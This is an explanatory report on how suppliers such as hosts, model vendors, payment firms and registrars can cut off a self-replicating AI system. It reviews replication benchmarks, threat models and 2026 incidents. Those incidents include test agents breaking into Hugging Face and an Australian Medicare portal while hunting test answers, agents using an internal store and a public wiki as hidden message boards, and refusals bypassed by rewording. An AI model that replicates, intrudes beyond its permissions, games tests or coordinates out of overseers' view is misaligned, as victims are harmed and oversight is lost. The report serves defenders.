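# Cutting off the external infrastructure of a self-replicating AI system

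## What a self-replicating AI system needs from outside suppliers

A self-replicating AI system starts working copies of itself on other machines without a person directing each copy. Computer worms have done something similar since the 1980s, but a worm is a small program that runs on whatever computer it reaches. An AI system relies on a large language model, and a capable model runs only on expensive processors that some company or person owns. The system usually also needs a server with an internet connection, a few accounts, a source of software and a way to pay. Other people supply nearly all of this and can withdraw it. Cutting off the system means getting them to do so, preferably all at the same time.

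How well cutting off outside infrastructure works depends on what the system copies. An AI agent, meaning a model set up to carry out tasks by itself, has two main parts, the model and a harness. The model consists of its weights, billions of numbers produced by training and stored in very large files. The harness is ordinary software that gives the model its task, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. A few text files hold the agent's instructions and memory. A system can copy all of this to a new machine, or it can leave the weights where they are and copy only the rest.

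*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, distinguishes an AI system's capability to replicate from its propensity to do so unprompted. The evidence it cites on propensity is mixed. In one study, more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. For suppliers, it hardly matters whether a system replicates unprompted, because a person may well launch one on purpose and the rented server looks the same either way.

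### Three kinds of replicator

An agent-file replicator copies only the harness and the text files. It calls a model that a company runs, through an application programming interface (API). The harness sends text over the internet to the company's servers, along with a secret key that identifies the paying account, and the servers return the model's reply. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that spread very quickly in early 2026, the files that distinguish one agent from another total about 50 KB, which a slow home connection uploads in well under a second.

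A weight-based replicator copies the model itself to each new machine. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, fill about 119 GB, more than two million times the size of those agent files. No API vendor can switch off such a copy, because it makes no API calls. It does need a machine with powerful graphics processors (GPUs). A weight-based replicator on rented machines has an account that the provider bills and can close, whereas one on hijacked machines has no such account because it breaks into the computers it uses.

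A botnet is a network of hijacked machines under common control. Botnets have long run on ordinary equipment. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) recounts that Mirai, which knocked Amazon, GitHub and Twitter offline for many users in 2016, consisted of things like cable routers and internet-connected cameras. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a study of Mirai, told Engadget that an AI botnet would probably not place a full copy of itself on every device. He expects each device to run a small coordination tool that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network, and he thinks "self-replicating" is somewhat of a misnomer for that. Unlike a set of complete copies, such a botnet would also depend on contact between its devices, since a device cut off from the rest could do very little alone.

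### The dependencies, one by one

| Dependency | Agent-file replicator | Weight-based, rented machines | Weight-based, hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | The model vendor's GPUs do the heavy work | GPUs from a compute supplier | Victims' GPUs |
| Hosting | A small, cheap server | Comes with the GPUs | Victims' machines and internet connections |
| Model access | Essential | None needed | None needed |
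| Names and channels | Only for contact between copies or with an operator | Same | Same, but essential if copies share the work of one model |
| File and code storage | Public source for the harness | Public source for the weights, or a direct copy | Same |
| Money | Server rent and API fees | GPU rent | Little or none |

Processors matter most to the weight-based kinds. Air and colleagues put the rent for the two H100 GPUs that run Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at $5–8 an hour, and for the single A100 that runs the smaller Qwen3.6-27B at $1–2. The suppliers range from the big cloud companies to small firms that rent out GPUs by the hour. When a supplier shuts down a machine, the copy on it stops immediately, but all other copies keep running. Replacing the machine requires opening an account elsewhere and installing the model again. A full replication took 30 to 60 minutes in Air and colleagues' tests.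 The dependence on data centres is weakening, as Qwen3.6-27B is already below the size limit that Epoch AI, a research group, sets for models that run on a top consumer graphics card.

Hosting means renting a computer, or a slice of one, in a data centre with a permanent internet connection. A weight-based replicator rents its hosting and processors as one package. An agent-file replicator needs only the cheapest server available, and some hosts give those away to attract customers, so it can replace a lost server within minutes. If a host withdraws service, only the copies on that host stop. When an AI system moves from its developer's machines to another company's GPUs, the developer can no longer unplug it, but the new company can if it knows which customer to investigate. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, describes such a move in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI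 internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* and concludes, "They can't unplug you," which is true only of the developer.

Model access is the dependency that an agent-file replicator cannot do without. If the API vendor revokes the key, every copy using it stops working at once, wherever its server is. The files survive, but they do nothing without a model. In principle, access is easy to replace, because a harness like OpenClaw can work with many models and switching takes little more than a new setting and a new key. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points to resellers such as OpenRouter, which offer many vendors' models and accept cryptocurrency. An agent can also get access without paying for it. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy AI server and caught an agent it named Skynet. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent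 engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, the agent looked for exposed models and leaked keys and ran at the victims' expense.

Names and communication channels let copies find each other or an operator. Every machine on the internet has a numerical address, which its host or internet provider assigns. A domain name such as example.com is a stable label that points to such an address, and its owner can redirect it when the machine behind it changes. Registrars sell domain names to customers, while registries run whole endings like .com and keep the master list. The domain name system (DNS) is the directory that translates names into addresses. When the 2016 Mirai attack hit Dyn, a large DNS provider, many users could no longer reach sites that had not been attacked themselves. Similarly, if a replicator loses its domain, its copies keep running but cannot find their meeting point. This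 disables a botnet that waits for orders but has little effect on a copy that already has its instructions. Copies can also use many other channels to communicate. Gulf News reports that in one incident, OpenAI's agents used a public wiki as their message board without the knowledge of its operators.

File and code storage sites supply new copies with software (GitHub) and model weights (Hugging Face). Removing a file from these sites slows the next copy but doesn't affect those already running. For popular software, removal may not even slow new copies, since duplicates can spread quickly. OpenClaw's code had about 51,000 public duplicates on GitHub within weeks of becoming popular. In Air and colleagues' experiment, most successful replicas got their weights through a direct transfer between the two machines. In a smaller number of runs, the agent chose to download the weights from Hugging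 Face without any suggestion from the researchers.

Then there is money. Qu and colleagues write the condition for an agent to pay its own way as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

To support itself, a self-replicating AI system needs its expected revenue over some period to cover the costs of running the model, outside tools and APIs, servers and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts. Most of these costs are paid to suppliers, so a supplier that raises its prices or entry requirements also weakens the system, without needing to identify any copies.

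Banks, card companies and payment processors can refuse a customer. A cryptocurrency wallet is harder to block because whoever holds its key controls the funds, and no company can disable the wallet at the protocol level, although an exchange or merchant can still refuse the coins. After payments stop, the copies keep running until the prepaid credit runs out or the host shuts them down for nonpayment.

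An agent could try to earn the money to pay for its own compute. Qu and colleagues mention one that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At Air and colleagues' prices, a week of continuous use costs $168–336 for a single A100 and $840–1,344 for two H100s. At the low end of the A100 range, the blog's income would roughly have covered one copy of a small model, with nothing left for growth. On a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects that Qu and colleagues cite, a leading agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is better treated as a starting point than as a limit. An agent could also avoid these costs by stealing compute.

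### One agent and everyone who could stop it

Suppose a person starts an agent on a laptop, gives it a payment card and an API key for a commercial model, and tells it to keep itself running. The agent opens an account with a hosting company and rents a small server. It downloads the harness, copies its 50 KB of files across and starts a second copy. These firms could then interfere:

- The hosting company can shut down the server. The data centre and the network carriers behind it can disconnect it as well, though they may cut off other customers in the process.
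- The model vendor can revoke the key or close the account. If the agent buys access through a reseller, the reseller can do the same.
- The bank that issued the card and the processor that handles the charge can block payment. If the agent pays in cryptocurrency, an exchange or the host's payment service may be able to.
- The email provider and the phone company can close the accounts that receive sign-up codes.
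- GitHub, or whichever site holds the harness, can take down the code.
- If the agent uses a domain name, the registrar, the registry and the company that answers DNS queries for it can each make the name stop working.
- If copies exchange messages over a chat service, the service can ban them.

A trivial piece of software thus depends on around a dozen firms. Only the host (with the companies behind it) and the model vendor can stop a running copy immediately. The others can make the next copy harder to start, gradually deprive the system of resources, or isolate its copies from each other.

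Suppose the system has grown to forty copies, ten at each of four hosts, all using the same key. A host that acts alone removes ten, and the other thirty can replace them the same day. The model vendor can stop all forty by revoking the key. But if the files also contain a key for a second vendor, a fallback setting in the harness brings all forty back, unless the hosts have shut down the servers in the meantime. The basic reason for suppliers to act together is that each one's action blocks a way the system could recover from another's.

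Qu and colleagues describe persistence as a race, which the system wins when

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

that is, when new copies appear faster than anyone removes old ones. In the simplest version, where each copy starts new ones at a constant rate and faces a constant risk of removal, the expected number grows or shrinks exponentially with the difference between the two rates. With one new copy per copy per day, and removals at half that rate, the population doubles about every 1.4 days. The inequality is a fair description of hosts hunting down servers one at a time. It fits a revoked key badly, because there the removals all happen in the same second and the previous growth rate is beside the point. What suppliers should look for, then, is whatever the copies have in common: a key, a payment account, a wallet. Qu and colleagues make the same observation about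 wallets, where a pool of funds that all copies share gives whoever else controls it a way to halt them by taking the money out.

### What experiments have shown

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, started much of this debate in November 2024 with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. As Air and colleagues summarise it, METR defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. METR thought that authorities probably could not shut down clusters of machines that the agents had hidden well. At that point nobody had shown a model breaking into a machine and installing itself there, so the argument was largely about what future models could do.

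*RepliBench*, published by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI in April 2025, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, installing copies on new machines, and staying on those machines. It tests them with 86 tasks in 20 families, run in a closed environment with simulated versions of outside services. In one task, the model had to sign up for an Amazon cloud account, including the email and text-message checks. In another, it had to create a copy that could itself make a further copy. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest variants of 9 families.

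In AISI's *RepliBench*, models handled compute providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments well. All of them failed a simulated know-your-customer check, which they had to fool with a generated selfie and a matching fake ID, and they had trouble setting up copies that kept running. When AISI presented the benchmark, it already expected better image generators to improve results on the identity check substantially, so the check could not be relied on as a lasting barrier. Because the benchmark tests each step separately, a model that passes the steps might still fail to put them together, though one that fails them probably cannot replicate.

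On 11 of the 20 evaluations, success rates rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by the summer of 2025, according to AISI's December 2025 trends report. The models were still better at obtaining money and compute than at installing copies and keeping them running, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

Air and colleagues joined the steps together in May 2026. In each run an agent on one machine received a single prompt, which told it to break into a second machine, extract the login details and install a working model there with its harness. The second machine ran a web application with a deliberate security hole. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered requests. Across the whole study they did more than 1,000 runs. The main results on the first target, leaving out runs in which the model refused,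 were these:

| Model running the agent | Weights it installed | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
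| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 0 of 47 |

As the middle column shows, only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so they installed another developer's model, and the 81% measures skill at breaking in and setting up software. Anthropic could have stopped the Claude agent, but the Qwen copies it installed would have kept running because they didn't depend on Anthropic.

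Counting refusals also lowers the rates. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and including those runs lowers its rate to 7%. GPT-5.4's rate drops to 15%. Refusals are weak protection, though, because Air and colleagues could often get past them by describing the task differently, and anyone who has a model's weights can train them away.

Air and colleagues also let a chain of replicas run without intervention after the first prompt. Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different security hole each time. They write that a replica "has no external dependencies once the transfer completes", which is true of the software, but the four machines were supplied by three rental companies, HyperStack, Spheron and JarvisLabs. Together, the three companies could have ended the whole chain,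 though none could have done it alone.

The targets were very weak. Each had one easily exploited vulnerability and no further defences, and each stored its login details where a real web application rarely would. The agent also knew the name of the machine to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly", as Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports, and pointed out that sending 100 GB through a company network for every new victim would be conspicuous. Air and colleagues accept much of this. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is finding GPU servers that are both reachable from the internet and easy enough to break into. That bottleneck applies only to replicators that hijack machines, since one that rents them has to get past a sign-up page and a payment check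 instead.

Later results in 2026 add to the evidence on the hijacking route but don't settle the question. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) spread through an isolated test network using a model that fits on a single GPU. Anthropic's experiments of October 2026 got small models running on cheap consumer devices but did not show such a model replicating unaided, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) still rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative", their lowest grade. However, their review covers only models released up to mid-2025 and relies on two studies that reached opposite conclusions. The rating is fair for that period, but the Palisade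 results came later.

Since METR wrote, autonomous replication has gone from a forecast to something a freely downloadable model can do on one rented GPU, at least against easy targets. Meanwhile, companies have given it less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but dropped it in 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. The evidence for METR's claim about hidden clusters has not changed. Nobody was looking for the copies in the Palisade experiment, so it cannot show how long they would have stayed hidden. Air and colleagues do compare their 30 to 60 minutes per copy with a published median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion.

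## Finding the system and alerting its suppliers

A median of ten days to detect an intrusion is only the first part of the delay. A company that finds an intruder on its own machines still doesn't know that the same system rents a server in Finland and keeps files at a storage firm, and few suppliers will close a customer's account on a hunch. Five things have to happen before a cut-off is complete:

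1. Somebody notices the activity. This may be a victim, a supplier, the model's developer or an outside researcher.
2. Investigators link the scattered signs to one system. Otherwise each victim treats its own copy as a separate break-in.
3. They work out which companies supply the system. A numerical address leads to a host, an API key to a model vendor, a domain name to a registrar.
4. They send each supplier evidence it can act on. A host needs the address and the exact time, for example, because it may since have given the address to another customer.
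5. They confirm that the service has ended and that the system hasn't come back under a new account.

The time to cut-off is the sum of the delays at these steps:

$$T_{\text{cut-off}} = D_{\text{notice}} + D_{\text{link}} + D_{\text{identify}} + D_{\text{report}} + D_{\text{confirm}}$$

The last term includes the time the supplier takes to act. If the system has several suppliers, investigators can take the last three steps for all of them at once, and the total time then depends on the slowest supplier.

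Delay is especially harmful when the system multiplies. At the rate used earlier, one new copy per copy per day, the number of copies grows by a factor of $e^{T}$ in $T$ days if nobody removes any, or about 150 in five days and 22,000 in ten. A system that rents its machines would run out of money long before it grew 22,000-fold. Still, while growth lasts, saving a day at any of the five steps divides the number of copies by about 2.7, so defenders should work on whichever step is easiest to shorten.

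### The July 2026 incident

Measured values for these delays are rare. The most detailed come from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as model weights. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that OpenAI was running internally, and they went looking for the answers. This was not a self-replicating system at large. The models ran on OpenAI's infrastructure, so OpenAI could stop them by itself once it knew. But the agents relied on several other firms' services for storage and relays, and two companies had to work out separately what they were dealing with. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

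| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 9 | They start using a Modal customer's open endpoint and an account at a storage platform |
| July 11–13 | They break into Hugging Face and move through its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents did it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, which begins stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
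| July 20 | The two companies compare findings and make the link |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| July 23 | OpenAI's staff report all work with the main model's family shut down |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had missed |

OpenAI took 21 days from July 8 to shut down the last related version: 11 to raise the alarm, one more to make the link and another nine to finish the shutdown. The last nine days were less serious than their number suggests, because OpenAI had blocked the hacking tests by July 20 and the version it found on July 29 had little traffic. Even so, OpenAI had full control of its own machines and still took six days to discover that its list of what it had shut down was incomplete. Nobody would start with such a list if the copies were spread over forty rented servers.

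OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded the store, responders found that they had also gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

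People at OpenAI had noticed the activity twice, but they had no rule for how to respond to such an alert, and the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet understand that agents in separate runs were working together. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying. It expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Only whoever runs the model can do this kind of monitoring, so a developer can't read the reasoning of a copy that runs on somebody else's GPUs.

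Hugging Face reacted much faster. The agents first extracted internal data from it early on July 11, and the last of their actions that it could reconstruct was about two and a half days later, on the afternoon of July 13. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models that sort its security alerts raised the alarm. It then used other models to read a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days, although it had to use an open-weight model because commercial ones refused the work. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerting to page somebody within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

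Most victims would do worse than Hugging Face. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, calls Hugging Face a unique target because it is an AI company that already used AI for its defence.

Outsiders could also have noticed the intrusion, because the agents left tools and stolen files in public Hugging Face repositories. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, reports that the company's monitoring software found two of these repositories during the intrusion and catalogued 544 objects. The uploads covered eight and a half hours on July 11 and 12 and included a cloud credential that was still valid at the time. HiddenLayer published its analysis on July 31. Automatic collection like this shortens the first delay only if a person reviews the results promptly and knows whom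 to call.

### How two companies saw that they had one incident

On July 16 Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not which model was behind the agent. It informed law enforcement and published a notice. The notice contained no server names or account names, so a reader at OpenAI had nothing to compare with OpenAI's own records. OpenAI got in touch only to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. (Its report dates this contact to July 17; Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts it on July 16, going by OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat conference.)

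A routine request to replace credentials revealed the link between the agents and an intrusion at Hugging Face. After the alert on July 19, OpenAI's staff followed the agents' trail to an account at a storage platform, which the report calls Organization 1. They preserved the files there and found Hugging Face credentials among them. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to replace these credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation.

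Any one of these matches could have misled the companies. Some of the Hugging Face credentials the agents used were in a public dataset, and the login for the Organization 1 account was in a public archive of leaked text, so an unrelated attacker might have found either. The server name is much stronger evidence because it pointed to a machine inside OpenAI's research environment. Coincidence was hardly plausible with all three matches, and the companies reached their conclusion within a day of the first.

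They might have got there sooner if Hugging Face had shared a short list of identifiers, such as the server name, with the customers who wrote in. That would have been enough if Hugging Face had already found the name by July 17. Sharing such a list needn't expose any secrets, because two companies can compare credentials by exchanging only their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that matches when the credentials match but doesn't reveal a long random key.

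### Who closed what

| Service | What the agents used it for | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research environment | Running the models | OpenAI stopped the tests on July 19–20 and the last related model version on July 29 |
| Hugging Face | The target itself; its public repositories also carried commands and stolen files | Hugging Face revoked credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and closed the way in |
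| An open endpoint run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company | A launchpad for the intrusion | Hugging Face recovered logs from it; OpenAI doesn't report who closed it |
| A user's account at Organization 1 | Storing tools, credentials and results | OpenAI preserved the files and set about removing the public ones |
| Public paste services, where anyone can post text | Returning results | OpenAI reports no removal |

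Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that OpenAI counted four accounts that its models had broken into, each on a different outside service, and promised to notify the services' owners directly. She also reports that the weak point at Modal was a customer's program, which ran on Modal's platform and was left open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal's own infrastructure was never compromised.

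This complicates the third and fourth steps. The launchpad's address leads to Modal, but the person who can fix the program is Modal's customer. The owner of the Organization 1 account had only lost a password. Both were victims too, and a supplier that closes such an account because of a complaint cuts off someone whose worst mistake was poor security. Closing the account for a few hours may still be right, but the report to the supplier should mention that the account holder is probably innocent, because the supplier will then phone the customer as well.

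The outside services also held much of the evidence. The Organization 1 files led OpenAI to Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions, partly from logs its staff retrieved from the launchpad while fighting off the intrusion. If either supplier had wiped its machine after a first complaint, the companies might have taken far longer to make the link. Investigators should ask a supplier to disconnect the machine or freeze the account and keep a copy of its contents. This takes a little longer than deletion but can save days in finding the other suppliers.

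### Eighty-eight days in Australia

The July incident moved quickly compared with another, in which the victim noticed nothing. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this only because the Hugging Face incident prompted it to review earlier training and test runs.

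Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces how OpenAI reported the breach, using emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10, at 2:42 a.m., the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about a "security vulnerability". The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check on Friday afternoon. They began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, September 15. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

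The breach was confirmed 88 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice it, then at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia, and the recipient took another five to verify the message. The 29-day gap is the most instructive because OpenAI already knew what had happened and whom it concerned. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts". HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, citing Guardian Australia, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on September 1, and that critics faulted the company for not raising the matter at the meeting.

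Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is sound advice for warning a victim, who loses little by checking some logs, but it is less clearly right for asking a supplier to cut off a customer, because a mistake can take an innocent business offline. Investigators could instead send the supplier an early message asking it to look into the customer and preserve data, and a later one, with the evidence attached, asking it to cut the customer off.

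Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. Other developers' cases look similar. IST reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs in July and found six, the earliest from April, in which Claude had reached the internet, gaining unauthorised access to three organisations' production systems.

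By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 GPUs to search some 50 petabytes of records, and it had notified more than 100 organisations. The search was possible because OpenAI had kept the records of its own agents. A weight-based replicator on rented or hijacked machines has no central record to search, so the first step depends almost entirely on victims, suppliers and outside researchers.

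### Drills, contacts and a common form

Researchers had been looking at these weak points well before the 2026 incidents. In April 2025, at a conference in Washington, the Institute for Security and Technology ran a tabletop exercise, in which participants play through an emergency in a meeting room. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the scenario, in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, then signs of foreign interference and vulnerable infrastructure. They had to decide how far to trust the information, whom to coordinate with and what response would be proportionate. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and he doubted that anyone could write one that covered every case.

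IST held a second exercise in June 2025. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that the two exercises exposed a gap between what AI researchers and policymakers know about such incidents. IST's August 2026 commentary adds that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. These are an organiser's impressions and include no measured response times. The roles IST names for the April exercise are government bodies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign states, such as China. Those roles are reasonable for a national security crisis, but they don't test whether a storage company would answer when contacted.

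CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* comes closer. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ran two exercises with companies and international partners on sharing information about AI security incidents. It planned to use the lessons in a guide for working together.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined every stage from detection to containment in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the US research institute RAND. They found no shared framework for recognising a loss of control and no clear threshold at which one should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. OpenAI's decision to let its tests continue after the alert of June 27 closely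 illustrates the missing threshold, because the responders had the facts but nothing obliged them to stop.

Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, and they want developers to write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. They suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting, track computing resources and set up disclosure channels, with protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. OpenAI's plan after the July incident covers some of this within the company. It sets severity levels that trigger escalation and names people who may halt a test or notify those affected.

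IST's warning levels, which run from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (people can no longer correct the system and harm is widespread), could serve as a common alarm scale. But they are too loosely defined for a supplier to use in deciding whether to wake somebody at night. IST put the July and August incidents at level 2, which is for isolated cases. In one of them, a Claude agent that AISI was testing invented online identities to push malicious code into a software project, and IST itself identified three of its warning signs in that incident. The description of level 4 includes three or more signs in a single case, but it is unclear whether that is enough by itself. A supplier that must decide within the hour needs a simpler trigger, such as evidence that a system is starting copies on other people's machines.

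There is no agreed form for the evidence either. IST noticed that the 2026 disclosures each gave a different amount of detail, and asks what a standard form should look like. The July incident suggests a short one: the account or server, the times in UTC, the other identifiers seen with it, a sample of the activity, what the sender wants the supplier to do, and a person to call back. The other identifiers matter most because they can show the recipient that it already has part of the evidence on the same case.

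The Medicare email reached an official address but sat there for a day and a half. A useful contact list would name, for each supplier, someone who answers at any hour and has the authority to suspend a service. RAND directs its recommendations mostly at governments and AI developers, so hosts, registrars and storage platforms would have to join both the list and the rehearsals. In a small exercise, the organisers could send a storage company an account name and a server name at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, then time how long the company takes to freeze the account, preserve the files and confirm both.

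## Hosting and compute providers

A host that answers a 2 a.m. call about one of its machines can do several things besides switching the machine off. Its options differ mainly in what they leave running:

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account | New rentals and changes through the customer's control panel | Often the machines themselves, until staff stop them separately |
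| Isolate the machine from the network | All contact with the outside, and so all further copying | The program. A weight-based copy keeps computing, while an agent-file copy waits for a model it can't reach |
| Block selected traffic | Contact with particular addresses, such as a victim's network | Everything else, including detours through other addresses |
| Save an image of the disk and memory | Nothing | Everything, though the host now has the evidence |
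| Shut the machine down | The copy on it | Copies elsewhere, and a disk from which the customer can restart if the account is still open |
| Delete the machine | The copy and its files | Copies elsewhere |
| Refuse the customer's return | New accounts with the same name, card or phone number | Accounts under another identity |

The host should first isolate the machine from the network, which takes seconds and stops the system from copying itself elsewhere. It should then save an image of the memory and disk before shutting the machine down, because shutdown erases the memory, which can hold an API key or the password to an encrypted disk. The host can usually save the memory from outside if the machine is virtual, meaning one of several simulated computers that share a physical one. When a customer has a whole physical machine, the host often can't do this and may be able to copy only the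 disk.

A complaint normally names one address, so in the earlier example of forty copies at four hosts, each host would still have nine more copies to find. Its staff can search for accounts with the same card, login key or sign-up address as the reported one. Outsiders can't do this search because they don't see customer records.

### Resellers

The firm that receives a complaint may not control the machine. Public registries list the company that holds a block of IP addresses, but that company may have leased them to somebody else. Firms that rent servers can also sublet them. Suppose a cloud company rents 200 servers to a reseller, which rents one of them to a customer. The cloud company can shut that server down but doesn't know who the customer is. The reseller has the customer's name and payment details, if anyone does, but it may be a two-person firm with no one on duty when the complaint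 arrives. If the cloud company stops waiting for the reseller and suspends its account, the other 199 servers go offline too.

Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge* suggests that such chains are now common among criminals. Hosts that served criminals used to run physical servers in countries with weak laws, but criminals now typically rent disposable virtual servers on cloud infrastructure.

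Resellers were also one reason for a US plan to make hosts check identities. In its proposed rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, warned that foreign resellers might not track who their customers are, so a legal demand for a customer's name could produce nothing. The agency guessed that half of US providers have at least one foreign reseller, but it couldn't count the resellers because providers treat that information as confidential. The hosting firms' trade association, i2Coalition (2024), objected that the proposal ignored the limits on what a provider can find out about customers. A contract could help if it required the reseller to staff an emergency contact and let the cloud company isolate a single machine without suspending the whole account.

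### McColo

One advantage of long supply chains for defenders is that if a host ignores complaints, the networks that connect it to the internet can still cut it off, as they did with McColo in 2008.

McColo was a Californian hosting company with servers in San Jose. According to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*, the people who controlled it were in Moscow. Its customers included fake pharmacies, distributors of child sexual abuse images and the operators of several large botnets (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). Spamhaus, which compiles blocklists of spam sources, and others had warned about McColo for several years, but complaints had achieved nothing. Then the Washington Post investigated McColo and showed its findings to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two networks that carried the company's traffic. Both withdrew their service, and McColo went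 offline on November 11, 2008.

Spam fell within hours. Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008) reports that IronPort, a maker of email filters, saw a drop of more than 40%. Spamhaus measured about 60%, and other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. Most of this variation is probably due to where people measured. A company that counted spam after its blocklists had rejected most botnet mail would see little change when the botnets stopped sending. Clayton found similar variation within one British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Mail to nonexistent addresses fell from as many as 900,000 messages a day to about 50,000, a far steeper drop than in spam overall.

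The control servers of six major botnets had lost contact with the computers they controlled. Those computers, in homes and offices around the world, were still infected and running but no longer received commands.

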